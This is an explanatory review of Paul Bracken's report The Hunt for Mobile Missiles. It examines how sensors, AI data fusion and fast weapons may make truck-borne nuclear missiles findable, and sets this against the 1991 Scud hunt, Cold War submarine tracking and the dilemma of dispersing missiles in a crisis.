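# Paul Bracken's The Hunt for Mobile Missiles: Nuclear Weapons, AI, and the New Arms Race

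## The report and the problem of hidden missiles

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* is a book-length report on nuclear strategy by Paul Bracken, a professor of management and political science at Yale University. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, published it in September 2020 with sponsorship from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. The report is about nuclear missiles carried and launched by trucks. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea all rely on such missiles, largely because they are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. Bracken thinks this protection is weakening because many cheap sensors, artificial intelligence that combines their data, and fast weapons are making it possible to find the trucks and strike them. He expects more dangerous crises and a new arms race to follow.

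The report has four parts. Part I explains Bracken's method and gives a short history of nuclear forces. Part II covers how states came to adopt mobile missiles and the problems of operating them. Part III covers new ways to find them, and Part IV covers the effects on crises and arms races. Readers who come from nuclear strategy will probably need the glossary at the back, since much of the vocabulary comes from marketing and management.

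Bracken had worked in both fields. *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) was part of a shift in early 1980s research from the theory of targeting to the practical difficulty of managing nuclear forces. *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) examined a world with many nuclear powers instead of two blocs. He teaches technology strategy at the Yale School of Management, and the report uses analytical frameworks taught in business schools. He writes that these frameworks help an analyst decide what to look at in a mass of technical detail, but do not predict anything.

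### Hardening and hiding

Cold War deterrence theory centers on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an enemy's first attack and strike back. If enough of them will survive, the enemy gains little by attacking first, and their owner has no need to fire quickly for fear of losing them. Otherwise, a crisis gives both sides a reason to shoot early. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, threaten this force. A state can protect its missiles by hardening or hiding them.

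Hardening means putting the missile in an underground silo of reinforced concrete, which withstands the ground shock of a nuclear burst unless the burst is very close. Both superpowers also spaced their silos so that one warhead could destroy at most one. This worked while missiles were inaccurate. Analysts measure accuracy by "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. Killing power rises with the square of accuracy, so cutting the radius from 400 metres to 100 makes a warhead sixteen times as lethal. By the 1980s a single warhead could, in theory, destroy a silo, and one missile could carry eight to twelve warheads, so an attacker could hope to destroy eight or more missiles with one. Later, laser and satellite guidance reduced the error to between one and five metres, close enough for a warhead with ordinary explosive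 to destroy a silo.

Hiding sidesteps this arithmetic, because accuracy is no use to an attacker who has nowhere to aim. The price is that hidden weapons are usually soft. Bracken sorts the main Cold War weapons into two classes on this basis, and his text supplies the reasons:

| Weapon | To find | To kill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easy | Hard | Satellites could photograph the sites from the early 1960s, but the concrete protected the missile from all but a very near burst |
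| Missile submarines at sea | Hard | Easy | Detection worked only at short range, but a torpedo or depth charge would sink a submarine once found |
| Bombers in the air or scattered to other airfields | Hard | Easy | Surveillance could not check every airfield in time, but the aircraft had no protection |

He cautions that the table describes one technological era. A weapon's place in it can also change within hours. Bombers parked at their home base were easy to find and easy to kill, since one nuclear air burst would destroy them all. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States moved bombers to alternate airfields, including Logan Airport in Boston, so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Similarly, a mobile missile in its garrison is as exposed as a parked bomber, and it becomes as well protected as a submarine only after somebody orders it onto the road.

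Hiding also fails more abruptly than hardening. A silo becomes gradually less safe as accuracy improves, and its owner can add more concrete. An unhardened weapon has no other protection once the enemy knows where it is. Its survival therefore depends on what Bracken calls "search", meaning whatever a state spends on finding targets rather than on hitting them accurately.

### What a launcher does

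A mobile missile travels on a transporter erector launcher (TEL). The missile lies flat while the vehicle is moving, and the crew cannot fire it in that position. They have to stop, steady the vehicle (some models drive spades into the ground) and raise the missile with hydraulic lifters. Better models adjust the pressure in each tyre to level the platform, and carry fireproof blankets so that the vehicle survives the blast and can fire again. A Soviet crew with a Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, could take as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire.

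Mobile missiles are older than nuclear ones. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley, 2006) traces them to Germany's V-2 rocket, which Hitler turned to when his air force could no longer strike deep into Allied territory. Both Cold War alliances fielded mobile missiles in Europe, but the United States never relied on land-based ones for strategic deterrence. The 1991 Gulf War made them attractive to other countries.

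### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force its army out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The missiles were inaccurate, and the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, thought them militarily insignificant. But they mattered politically, because the coalition's Arab members might leave if Israel retaliated. The air force therefore had to hunt for the launchers, whether or not its generals wanted to.

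Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (one flight by one aircraft each) against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992). Those targets included factories and fixed sites as well as launchers. The Air Force chief of staff said the job took about three times the effort his service had expected. Iraq still fired 86 missiles by the article's count, and 88 by another.

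Pilots reported striking about 100 mobile launchers, but no kills from the air were confirmed. The official post-war study of the air campaign, which the US Department of Defense cites in *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, concluded that most, and possibly all, of these targets were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to a sensor. Patrolling aircrews saw a mobile launcher on 42 occasions, but could locate it precisely enough to release a weapon on only eight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports the claim of one critic, who drew partly on a wartime Scud analyst at Schwarzkopf's headquarters, that the raids "did not destroy a single mobile launcher". American special forces, who searched western Iraq by night in four-wheel-drive vehicles, claimed as many as a dozen kills, but no solid proof of those turned up either. United Nations inspectors found a good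 part of the launcher force intact after the war.

The coalition's main problem was finding the launchers. The western search area covered some 29,000 square miles. Iraqi crews hid in culverts and under highway bridges, set out high-quality decoys, and had cut the time to set up and fire to under half an hour. A launcher looked much like any other truck on radar and infrared. When a British ground team found a target, 50 minutes or more could pass before an aircraft attacked it. The coalition had only two of the new radar aircraft built to follow moving vehicles, and these were also needed for other missions. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, argued afterwards that with more of these aircraft the coalition might have learned to recognise the pattern of Scud activity and hunted far more effectively. Bracken's later thesis applies the same reasoning to many more kinds of sensor.

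Defenders of the campaign pointed to the rate of fire, which Air & Space Forces Magazine puts at five launches a day in the first ten days and one a day after that. Harassment probably explains some of the fall, although launches picked up again in the last week of the war. But the rate of fire is the wrong test for a nuclear force. Cutting an enemy from five launches a day to one matters a good deal when the warheads are conventional, but if they are nuclear, the prospect of one getting through may be enough to deter the attack.

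Bracken writes that precision bombing destroyed nearly all of Iraq's fixed sites in the Gulf War, while its mobile missiles escaped using what he describes as 1950s technology and simple tactics. He dates a systematic worldwide move to mobile missiles from that war. Stanley, a US Air Force officer, agrees that other countries noticed the failed hunt, and quotes an Indian army chief's summary of the war's lesson: "Don't fight the United States unless you have nuclear weapons".

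Bracken acknowledges that the war was only one of several causes. After the Soviet collapse, Russian engineers sold their knowledge abroad and Russia sold launchers. China, he says, bought vehicles built for the Soviet SS-20 missile. Moscow had deployed mobile missiles such as the SS-20 well before 1991, so the war spread the practice but did not start it. Missiles were also cheaper to run than an air force, and each additional one cost less than the last. They were easier to command, too. In the 1967 war with Israel, by Bracken's account, Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser did not learn for two days that he had lost his air force on the ground. To the buyers, it seemed that a leader with missiles needed little more than a channel for the launch order. In the 1990s they could see that weapons had become far more accurate, but few people foresaw that the search for moving targets might improve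 as well.

### From "cyber" to "AI"

Bracken first made the argument four years before the report, when he hardly mentioned AI. In *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability*, a 2016 article in the journal *Orbis*, he argued that cyber war technologies were spilling over into precision strike and nuclear missions. He attributed this to old weaknesses of mobile missiles combined with big data analytics, computer vision and related information systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute published a companion essay online that April, *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, which opens with the claim that the hunt is getting "faster, cheaper, and better". He has repeated the phrase in nearly everything he has written on the subject since.

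The examples in the essay come from police work and shops. Patrol cars read thousands of number plates in a few minutes and check them against a list. A radio beacon in a store aisle detects a customer's phone, looks up the owner's buying habits and sends a discount coupon within seconds. Bracken asks the reader to replace the customer's phone with a missile crew's, and the coupon with a drone or cruise missile. He calls big data analytics the "linchpin", without which the search would yield only random sightings and lucky intercepts. The essay does not mention artificial intelligence. *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, which he wrote for the online journal The Strategy Bridge in January 2017, mentions AI once, as a way to translate the overheard conversations of technicians in a missile convoy.

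By May 2020, AI headed Bracken's list of technologies behind the hunt for mobile missiles. That month he gave an online seminar at the National Defense University, a US military college, under a title that included what became the report's subtitle, *Nuclear Weapons, AI, and the New Arms Race*. The seminar summary lists AI ahead of cyber, drones, cloud computing, data analytics and hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound). It also includes the business frameworks of value chains, touchpoints, information chains and "dominant designs". When the report came out in September, "innovation platforms" had replaced "dominant designs".

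The 2016 and 2020 versions make much the same argument. Both start from the point that mobile missiles always had serious weaknesses, which the strategist Herman Kahn had listed in *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. Both argue that no single sensor is enough. Both warn that a working system has to be built deliberately, and that a state that merely buys more drones will find only the occasional missile, by luck. The main difference is that the 2016 version relies on data analytics to connect the system, while the 2020 version relies on AI, which has to "aim" the sensors, pick the targets out of their data and pass them to the weapons. To some extent this is a new name for the same component. The thesis therefore depends on somebody being able to combine scattered and unreliable reports into a location before the truck moves, rather than on any particular advance in AI.

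The 2020 report also adds substance to the 2016 essay. Bracken gives much more space to the great powers' hunt for each other's forces, and to a motive for it that has little to do with missiles. None of these powers wants to fall behind in the military use of AI, and the hunt is a convenient mission for developing it. He expands on the danger of sending missiles out of their bases during a crisis, which the essay mentions only in a phrase. He adds that the side hiding its missiles could use AI to forge images, voices and intercepts that show missiles where there are none.

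Scholars of cyber conflict have cited the earlier version of Bracken's argument. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which uses war games to study how cyber weapons might lead to nuclear escalation, lists his 2016 work with that of four other writers on the subject, and his 1983 book among the older studies of nuclear command. It also argues that writers in this literature may largely agree that cyber weapons create dangerous incentives to use nuclear ones, but cannot say which paths to disaster are more likely than others, or how leaders would see the threat in an actual crisis. Bracken had more or less conceded the point in *The Strategy Bridge* in 2017, where he called predictions of what countries will do in a crisis less convincing than the recognition that a large change was under way.

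## Bracken's case that mobile missiles can be tracked

Bracken bases his argument on the difficulty of operating mobile missiles. Carrying nuclear weapons by truck has always been awkward, and by his account the countries that took it up after the Cold War have not solved the old problems. Each problem leaves traces that a sensor can pick up, such as a burst of radio calls or a fuel truck parked in an odd place, so his argument does not require a breakthrough sensor that sees through forests and mountains.

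### The weaknesses that come with moving

Bracken prefers to call the larger mobile missiles "portable" or "relocatable" because they can use only some routes. A long-range missile's fuel makes it heavy, so it needs a large launcher. Some roads cannot bear the load, some overpasses are too low, and a launcher that leaves the road may sink into mud where a drone can see it. A commander who wants to avoid satellites will also avoid long stretches of open highway and perhaps avoid moving in daylight. The total area of Pakistan or North Korea is therefore a poor guide to the area an enemy has to search. Engineers can open new routes, but that takes days at best and possibly months.

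A missile in a silo receives its orders through a buried cable, and headquarters always knows where it is. A crew on the road usually has to rely on radio, and besides the order to fire, it needs instructions on where to go, when to move and how to aim from its new position. In Cold War Europe, NATO didn't let its missile crews choose their own routes, so when a traffic accident blocked the road, they had to wait for headquarters to work out another way round. A broken axle or a missing spare part causes similar delays. Nearly all countries with mobile missiles also keep the nuclear warheads separate in peacetime, under guards with their own chain of command, so it takes more messages to bring the missile and warhead convoys together before a launch. An eavesdropper can study the pattern of all these messages as well as their content.

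Fuel trucks, communications vans, repair teams and guards follow the launcher, sometimes along with engineers to pull a stuck vehicle out of a ditch. Finding any of them may be nearly as good as finding the missile. Many of these people are young and own mobile phones, and Bracken doubts that all of them will obey an order to switch their phones off.

All this is expensive, and commanders can save money most easily by cutting exercises. Crews learn most from their first few rehearsals, so a force that rarely rehearses will make its beginner's mistakes in a real crisis, with long halts and many calls to headquarters.

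Launchers are also easy to damage. The missile's container keeps out rain and dust, but a rifle bullet will go through it. Cold War studies indicated that even a very heavy truck will turn over at a blast pressure of four to five pounds per square inch, which a nuclear weapon can easily produce at a distance. An attacker with nuclear weapons or cluster bombs therefore does not need a launcher's exact position, which makes the search easier as well as the strike.

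Mobile missile units are also vulnerable to insiders. Guarding warheads is dull, low-status work, and the United States struggled to keep good people in it. A 1977 Hudson Institute study that Bracken co-wrote found that the more serious an accident was, the less likely anyone was to report it to headquarters. Newer nuclear states are short of trained technicians, and Bracken expects them to post anyone with the right skills straight to a unit. A foreign agent in such a post could report the unit's movements or sabotage its computers.

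Much of this evidence is American and several decades old. Bracken infers that newer nuclear states have the same troubles, probably worse, but he has little direct evidence about their crews. The weaknesses alone also do not make a launcher findable. Iraq's Scud force had many of them in 1991 and still escaped. Bracken's argument therefore requires that the hunters have become much better at noticing these weaknesses.

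### Touchpoints

In marketing, a touchpoint is any contact between a company and a customer, such as a television advertisement or a website visit. Firms that list their touchpoints often find more than they expected. Bracken treats the missile as the customer and a foreign intelligence service as the company, so a touchpoint becomes any contact through which the service can observe the missile, its crew or its support. His diagram has twenty touchpoints. Only four existed in the Cold War, when, he writes, there was little beyond satellite passes, spy-plane flights, radio intercepts and spies' reports.

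Some of the twenty observe from above, such as satellites, drones and radars that can follow several vehicles at once. Others work at street level, including security cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition. Phones and computers can reveal a crew member's location or the contents of a unit's maintenance files. An oil-change schedule, for example, suggests how far a launcher has driven and so how often its crew trains. Human sources include spies and ordinary people who post what they see on social media. A few sensors detect physical traces, such as the vibration of a particular engine or the hollow space of a tunnel.

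Most of these would register people and vehicles near the missile, not the missile itself. If officers, guards and drivers all report for duty at an odd hour, an alert may have begun well before the first launcher moves. Bracken thinks the quantity of data is manageable. He supposes that perhaps 20,000 people work in the missile program of a country like North Korea or Pakistan. He reads official figures for 2017 as showing that American intelligence sifted about 500 million records of calls and messages to follow about 50 terrorism suspects. But that comparison covers only the processing of data. Those records came from American phone companies, whereas a missile hunter would first have to get into a hostile state's networks.

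The count of twenty also makes the case look a little stronger than it is. One entry is a mapping technique used by robot vacuum cleaners, which would help a drone navigate but is hardly a separate source of information about missiles. Phone hacking, radio beacons and location analytics all depend largely on the phones that crews carry, so a unit that really did leave its phones behind would escape all three. Cameras are densest in cities, while launchers can hide in the countryside. Bracken concedes that rural networks are thinner, but answers that a camera in open country can see farther.

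None of this refutes Bracken's argument, because he does not claim that any one touchpoint will always find the missile or that all of them will prove feasible. It does mean that his argument depends mostly on combining them.

### The value chain

Bracken treats the hunt as a "value chain", the business-school term for the linked steps by which an organisation produces something. His five steps are collection, fusion, assessment, distribution and operations. Collection gathers reports, and fusion combines them into one estimate of where the target is. In assessment, officers and political leaders decide what the estimate means. Distribution sends the location to commanders and weapons. Operations are whatever action follows, which could be a strike, a move to higher readiness or a political warning.

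AI is useful mainly for data fusion, because there is far too much video and phone data for people to go through. Software can search drone footage for the long, narrow shape of a launcher and compare the result with other reports. If one camera picks up a suspect vehicle, the software can also turn other cameras towards the streets the vehicle is likely to reach next. Bracken's 2016 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute compares this with Uber, which sends cars to districts where it expects customers, and with insurers, who give each driver a risk score. A hunter would score each missile by the chance of finding it in a given place and by how much damage it could do, then search accordingly.

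AI might also take over part of assessment. Bracken is uneasy about that and wants senior politicians to stay involved, as President Eisenhower did when he insisted on approving every U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union.

Delays at the later steps can cancel out everything gained from the sensors. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the Navy had told almost nobody where the ship was. Finding aircraft that were ready and not fitted for nuclear bombs took 24 hours, and by then it was too late. Bracken contrasts this with the history of the cruise missile. In Afghanistan, a missile at first took 24 to 48 hours to reach a newly found target, largely because officials in Washington had to review the strike. Databases of sensitive sites and a simpler review cut the time between finding a target and firing to an hour or less, with no change to the missile. He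 expects the hunt for launchers to gain most from improvements of this kind.

### "Faster, cheaper, and better"

Bracken uses "faster" to mean that reports now arrive almost as events happen. Cold War photographs and intercepts took two to four days to collect and process. He estimates that speed has improved about a hundredfold, which would cut the delay to between half an hour and an hour.

A rough calculation helps to judge that figure. Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour. Half an hour after a sighting, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 20 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the delay. A real road network would shrink both areas. Even a hundredfold improvement may therefore be too slow, unless a sensor keeps tracking the launcher after the first sighting.

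These technologies are cheaper because shops, carmakers and phone companies have already paid to develop most of them, and mass production lowers the price. Bracken gives few figures, but *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives some for satellites. A French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and had a ground resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat from the company Planet weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day. Planet's 21 SkySats, which together cost about a quarter as much to build as the two SPOTs, can do so six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise that to as many as 30.

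Thirty visits a day would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes, so such satellites could not follow a moving truck by themselves. Fetter and Sankaran also look to a combination of systems, writing that autonomous vehicles with sensors and machine learning, guided by updates from small satellites, could "in principle" identify and track launchers.

"Better" is the most important of the three words. It means that several kinds of sensor, each unreliable, can together give a good estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 other trucks, and that a sensor correctly flags 90% of the launchers but also wrongly flags 1% of the other trucks. It will produce 90 true hits and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If a second, equally accurate sensor checks every alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will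 confirm 81 of the 90 launchers and only 10 of the 1,000 trucks.

| Second sensor | Launchers flagged | Other trucks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Repeats a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Repeats all of the first sensor's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

The improvement depends on the sensors making independent errors. If both respond to a long shape under a tarpaulin, a lorry loaded with pipes will fool them both. Bracken would mix sensors that work on different physical principles, since a phone signal, a drone video and a satellite image are unlikely to mislead for the same reason. That is sensible, though a good decoy might be built to fool several at once. He is less careful in describing this independence, calling the data streams "correlated" in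 one chapter and the technologies "independent" in another.

Both descriptions can be true. A traffic jam on camera and the phone calls that follow it are correlated, and a hunter can use the jam to anticipate the calls. Only the errors have to be independent, a distinction Bracken never makes.

The second check also raises the number of launchers missed from 10 out of 100 to 19. A third sensor of the same quality would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms but raise the number missed to about 27. Real fusion software could miss fewer by weighing the evidence and looking again, instead of requiring every sensor to agree. Still, anyone hoping to disarm a nuclear power would have to worry about the launchers that were missed.

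Bracken insists that a hunter must build the five steps as one system, but that system also needs years of observations. Software cannot spot unusual behaviour until it has learned what is usual, and it cannot recognise a truck by its engine unless somebody has already recorded that engine. Bracken recalls that the United States took more than ten years to build the organisations that made full use of its Cold War spy planes and satellites.

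Bracken expects many countries to cut their missile exercises, but he does not discuss the difficulty this creates for the hunter. He says no country has ever fully dispersed its nuclear missiles, so the hunter has to learn from exercises. A badly rehearsed force may well give off more signals when it finally moves, but it will have given the hunter less to study beforehand.

### Max-min theory

The hider can also respond during those years. To describe the contest, Bracken revives max-min theory from 1960s operations research. Danskin's *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967) dealt with cases in which one side has to move first, knowing that the other will see the move and choose the best counter. His examples were Minuteman, the American silo missile, and Polaris, the submarine missile. Nobody could conceal programs of that size, so the planner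 had to assume that the opponent would find the best division of effort between attacking silos and hunting submarines.

In Bracken's version, the moves are investments spread over many years. The hider decides how to base its missiles, and the hunter then invests in accuracy or search. The numbers below are invented and show how many missiles survive an attack.

| The hider builds | Survivors if the hunter invests in accuracy | Survivors if the hunter invests in search | Worst case |
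|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Mobile missiles | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The hider cannot count on the 60 or the 50, because the hunter chooses second. The hunter will invest in accuracy if the hider builds silos, leaving 10, and in search if the hider builds mobile missiles, leaving 20. The hider therefore chooses mobile missiles and keeps 20, the larger of the two minimums. If better search then cuts the 20 to 5, silos become the better choice because their worst case is still 10, even though neither kind of missile has changed.

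The order of moves matters. If the hunter had to commit first, the hider could respond to accuracy with mobile missiles and keep 50 missiles, or to search with silos and keep 60. The hunter would therefore choose accuracy, and 50 missiles would survive instead of 20. In a journal paper on the theory, Danskin wrote that problems in which the second player knows the first player's choice before acting are "not games in the usual sense".

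The example assumes an all-or-nothing choice, which real states can avoid. If the hider splits its force evenly, and losses in each half stay proportional to its size, at least 30 missiles survive whatever the hunter does, even after the improvement in search. On these numbers, a state that relies on mobile missiles alone is by far the most vulnerable.

A country that hides its missiles also has to plan for how search might improve, since a new force can take a decade or more to build. Government Executive (2018) reported on workshops at RAND, an American research organisation, for specialists in nuclear security and AI. RAND concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

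Bracken presents max-min as a more useful alternative to the usual "two-strike" models, in which one side attacks and the other retaliates with what is left. He overstates the contrast, because the operations research paper *A Strategic Weapons Exchange Allocation Model* treats a two-strike exchange as a max-min problem. His use of max-min is new in that the moves are budgets, which can be spent on search among other things.

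### The missing numbers

To apply the theory to a real rivalry, an analyst would need to know how much sooner a hunter finds a launcher for each extra dollar spent on search. Bracken writes that doubling the spending during the Cold War would probably have made little difference, and his thesis implies that extra spending now makes a large one. But he doesn't estimate the return for either period. He gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any sensor against a launcher. He quotes prices for a few gadgets, but he doesn't give the cost of a working system or a date by which one country could track another's force. Secrecy explains some of these gaps, though he could have worked through a range of assumptions.

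The business comparisons do not fill the gap. They are useful for finding delays and neglected sources of information, and someone who studied only satellites would probably have missed the hours lost to reviews in Washington. But most shoppers are not hiding from retailers. A retailer can also profit when only a few customers use a coupon, and sending one to the wrong person costs almost nothing. An attacker going after nuclear missiles needs to find nearly all of them, and a mistake could start a war.

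Bracken predicts that progress in tracking is "likely to be rapid" and that search will become continuous over the next decade. These predictions may be right, but they rest on his reading of commercial technology. His frameworks, which are not meant to predict, offer no way to test that reading.

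## The Cold War precedent and the dangers Bracken foresaw

Bracken's main precedent for the hunt for mobile missiles is anti-submarine warfare, the effort to find, follow and destroy submarines. For most of the Cold War, he writes, the Soviet navy lacked the ships, communications and sensors to search the oceans where American missile submarines patrolled. At best it might have sunk one or two by luck. But by the 1980s the US Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had broken into the communications of the Soviet missile submarine force, and new sensors helped to find the submarines in certain waters. The Navy's plan to use these advances in a war became known as the maritime strategy.

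Bracken covers all this in a couple of pages, citing *The Admirals' Advantage* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2014), a history by Christopher Ford and David Rosenberg that grew out of a classified Navy project and a 1998 symposium. But he bases one of his larger warnings on this Cold War precedent. He argues that submarine hunting, accurate multiple-warhead missiles and President Reagan's missile defence plans together gave the United States a theoretical first-strike capability, which produced "paranoia" and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow. He thinks AI, cyber attack and launcher tracking could combine in the same way today.

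### How the Navy tracked submarines

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by the political scientists Long and Green (2015), is the fullest public account of the tracking, which first relied on the way sound travels in the ocean. Sound travels fast near the warm surface, slows as the water cools with depth, and speeds up again where the pressure is high. Because sound bends towards the slower layer, it can stay trapped there and travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The Navy listened to this layer with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS.

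Geography also helped, because early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range and boats from the western bases had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS showed roughly where a boat was, and patrol aircraft or a quiet American attack submarine then closed in. The attack submarine sometimes followed the boat for an entire patrol. If it lost the boat, the aircraft and SOSUS could often find it again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

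In the 1970s the Soviet navy adapted by deploying new Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from seas close to home. Surface ships, aircraft and other submarines could protect them there. These defended waters, which Western analysts called bastions, were too shallow to contain the ocean layer that carries sound over long distances. Soviet shipyards also built quieter submarines, which sonar could detect only at shorter range.

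The Americans responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays, microphones they could lay at short notice, and attack submarines that waited for a Delta to leave port. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned about patrol tactics, timing and maintenance problems. Intelligence centres combined this into a daily report on every Soviet submarine. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify boats by hull number and knew which were at sea.

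This supports Bracken's view that a hunter needs several sources and an organisation to combine them. It fits less well with his claim that doubling Cold War spending on search would have achieved little, because decades of spending on the search for submarines achieved a great deal well before AI. However, the most confident assessments of that search come from people who ran it, and no war ever tested those assessments.

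The most valuable intelligence was about how the Soviets planned to use their fleet, rather than where particular boats were. American admirals had long assumed that in a war the Soviet fleet would come out and attack Atlantic shipping. Analysts at CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy, concluded from Soviet military writings that it would stay home to guard its missile submarines. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that the Navy changed its mind only after intercepts and human sources high in the Soviet leadership confirmed the idea. Anyone hunting mobile launchers would likewise gain a lot from knowing the dispersal plan in advance, which no camera can show.

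### What Moscow feared

The Soviet bastions existed before the US Navy designed its maritime strategy to threaten them. The Navy planned to destroy Soviet missile submarines early in a war, while the fighting was still conventional, and to keep the Soviet fleet too busy defending them to do anything else. In peacetime, it sent attack submarines towards Soviet waters in well-publicised surges and reportedly practised sinking missile submarines under the polar ice.

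Much of this was meant to frighten the Soviets. Ford and Rosenberg describe a secret Navy panel that gave much of its attention to "perception management", and they acknowledge that the plan may have been partly a bluff. Critics feared that Soviet leaders might fire their submarine missiles early rather than lose them. Admiral William Small, who led the panel, later said that "no one knew or should have tried to really know" whether the strategy was destabilising.

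Moscow seems to have taken the threat seriously. Long and Green, following the naval historian Owen Coté, infer this from Soviet behaviour, which drew on reports from a spy ring inside the US Navy. But it is hard to say how much of the Soviet alarm came from submarine hunting and how much from accurate missiles or missile defence, and Bracken does not try to separate these causes. His analogy works best as a warning that a rival may react to a capability whether or not it would work in a war.

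### A closer precedent on land

The United States also planned for attacks on Soviet mobile missiles. Bracken barely uses this precedent, although it is much closer to his subject. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a road launcher, and was developing the SS-24, which travelled by rail. That July, Reagan ordered an urgent program to attack such targets. According to a declassified NSA history, the program aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

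Long and Green describe two ways intercepted signals could help find the launchers. Satellites could locate a transmission, but only to within several kilometres. Analysts could also listen to the messages. If a crew reported reaching "Location XYZ", and earlier observation had linked that name to a particular clearing, the analysts would know exactly where the crew was. This required codebreaking and years of mapping. The Pentagon also paid for a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

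Hitting a launcher was also difficult. A 1988 analysis suggested that the Air Force could cut the time needed to re-aim ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Their flight would take roughly another half hour. By then, a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within nearly 1,400 square kilometres, though the roads would limit where it could go. Planners therefore expected to need a barrage of nuclear warheads.

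How well this worked is still secret. Censors blacked out both pages on the subject in the NSA history. Long and Green rely on hints, such as a Russian officer's remark, based on Western press reports, that intercepts had given away the rail missiles. They conclude that the tracking had "at least some success" and take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked. Even if the program had met its goal, a quarter to a half of the missiles could have survived.

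They also argue that the failed Scud hunt of 1991 is a poor guide. The coalition had not mapped Iraq's launch sites beforehand, and the Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, which left little to intercept. A nuclear force would probably need faster communications. That is plausible, but a government that feared interception enough might accept the delays.

Mobile launchers are therefore easier to hunt than submarines in some ways and harder in others. They are confined to roads, travel with support vehicles, and their crews probably report in more often than submarine crews do. But an American submarine could follow a Soviet one through international waters for weeks with torpedoes ready to fire, while a launcher stays inside its own country, protected by air defences. A launcher can also sit under a roof with its engine off, whereas a nuclear submarine always has some machinery running.

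### Stay put or disperse

Mobile launchers are hidden only after they leave their garrisons, so in a crisis a leader must decide whether to send them out. Bracken thinks that ordering them all out would be the most provocative decision a leader ever makes. If the launchers stay in and the enemy attacks, the country may lose its deterrent in a single strike. If they move out, the enemy may think the leader is preparing to fire, and strike while they are still dispersing rather than wait for a full attack. Even if nobody attacks, moving the weapons raises the risk of an accident.

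The nearest precedent is the American bomber dispersal during the Cuban missile crisis, which did not provoke a Soviet attack. Bracken takes little comfort from it because the United States did not know where all the Soviet missiles were in 1962, whereas a major power may soon be able to find a rival's launchers and destroy them with conventional weapons.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 40 missiles, of which 2 would survive an attack on their garrisons but 30 would survive if dispersed. Dispersal is alarming, but once it is complete, the enemy has little reason to attack. If better tracking cuts the number of survivors from 30 to 6, dispersal is just as alarming but gives much less protection. The country's leader may then consider firing first.

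Bracken expects conventional weapons to make an attack more tempting, since they would kill fewer civilians than nuclear weapons. Such an attack would still risk nuclear retaliation. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck China's nuclear forces.

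Bracken says that, as far as he knows, his is the first serious analysis of the dispersal decision. Long and Green had already pointed out that a threatened country would want to disperse its weapons and delegate launch authority, and that visible signs of this would tempt Washington to strike. But they gave the problem only a paragraph, while Bracken goes through it step by step.

### The ladder

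He treats dispersal as a ladder of separate decisions. Each one makes retaliation easier but weakens the leader's control or alarms the enemy.

| Step | What the owner gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Move the missiles | They are harder to hit | The enemy sees crews, convoys and a busier headquarters |
| Move the warheads from storage | They can reach the missiles quickly | Accident, theft or ambush on the road |
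| Join warhead and missile | The weapon is nearly ready | Leaders lose much of their physical control |
| Send the unlocking codes | The crew can launch a working weapon | A rogue or mistaken launch becomes easier |
| Delegate launch authority | Killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation | A crew that loses contact may fire by mistake |

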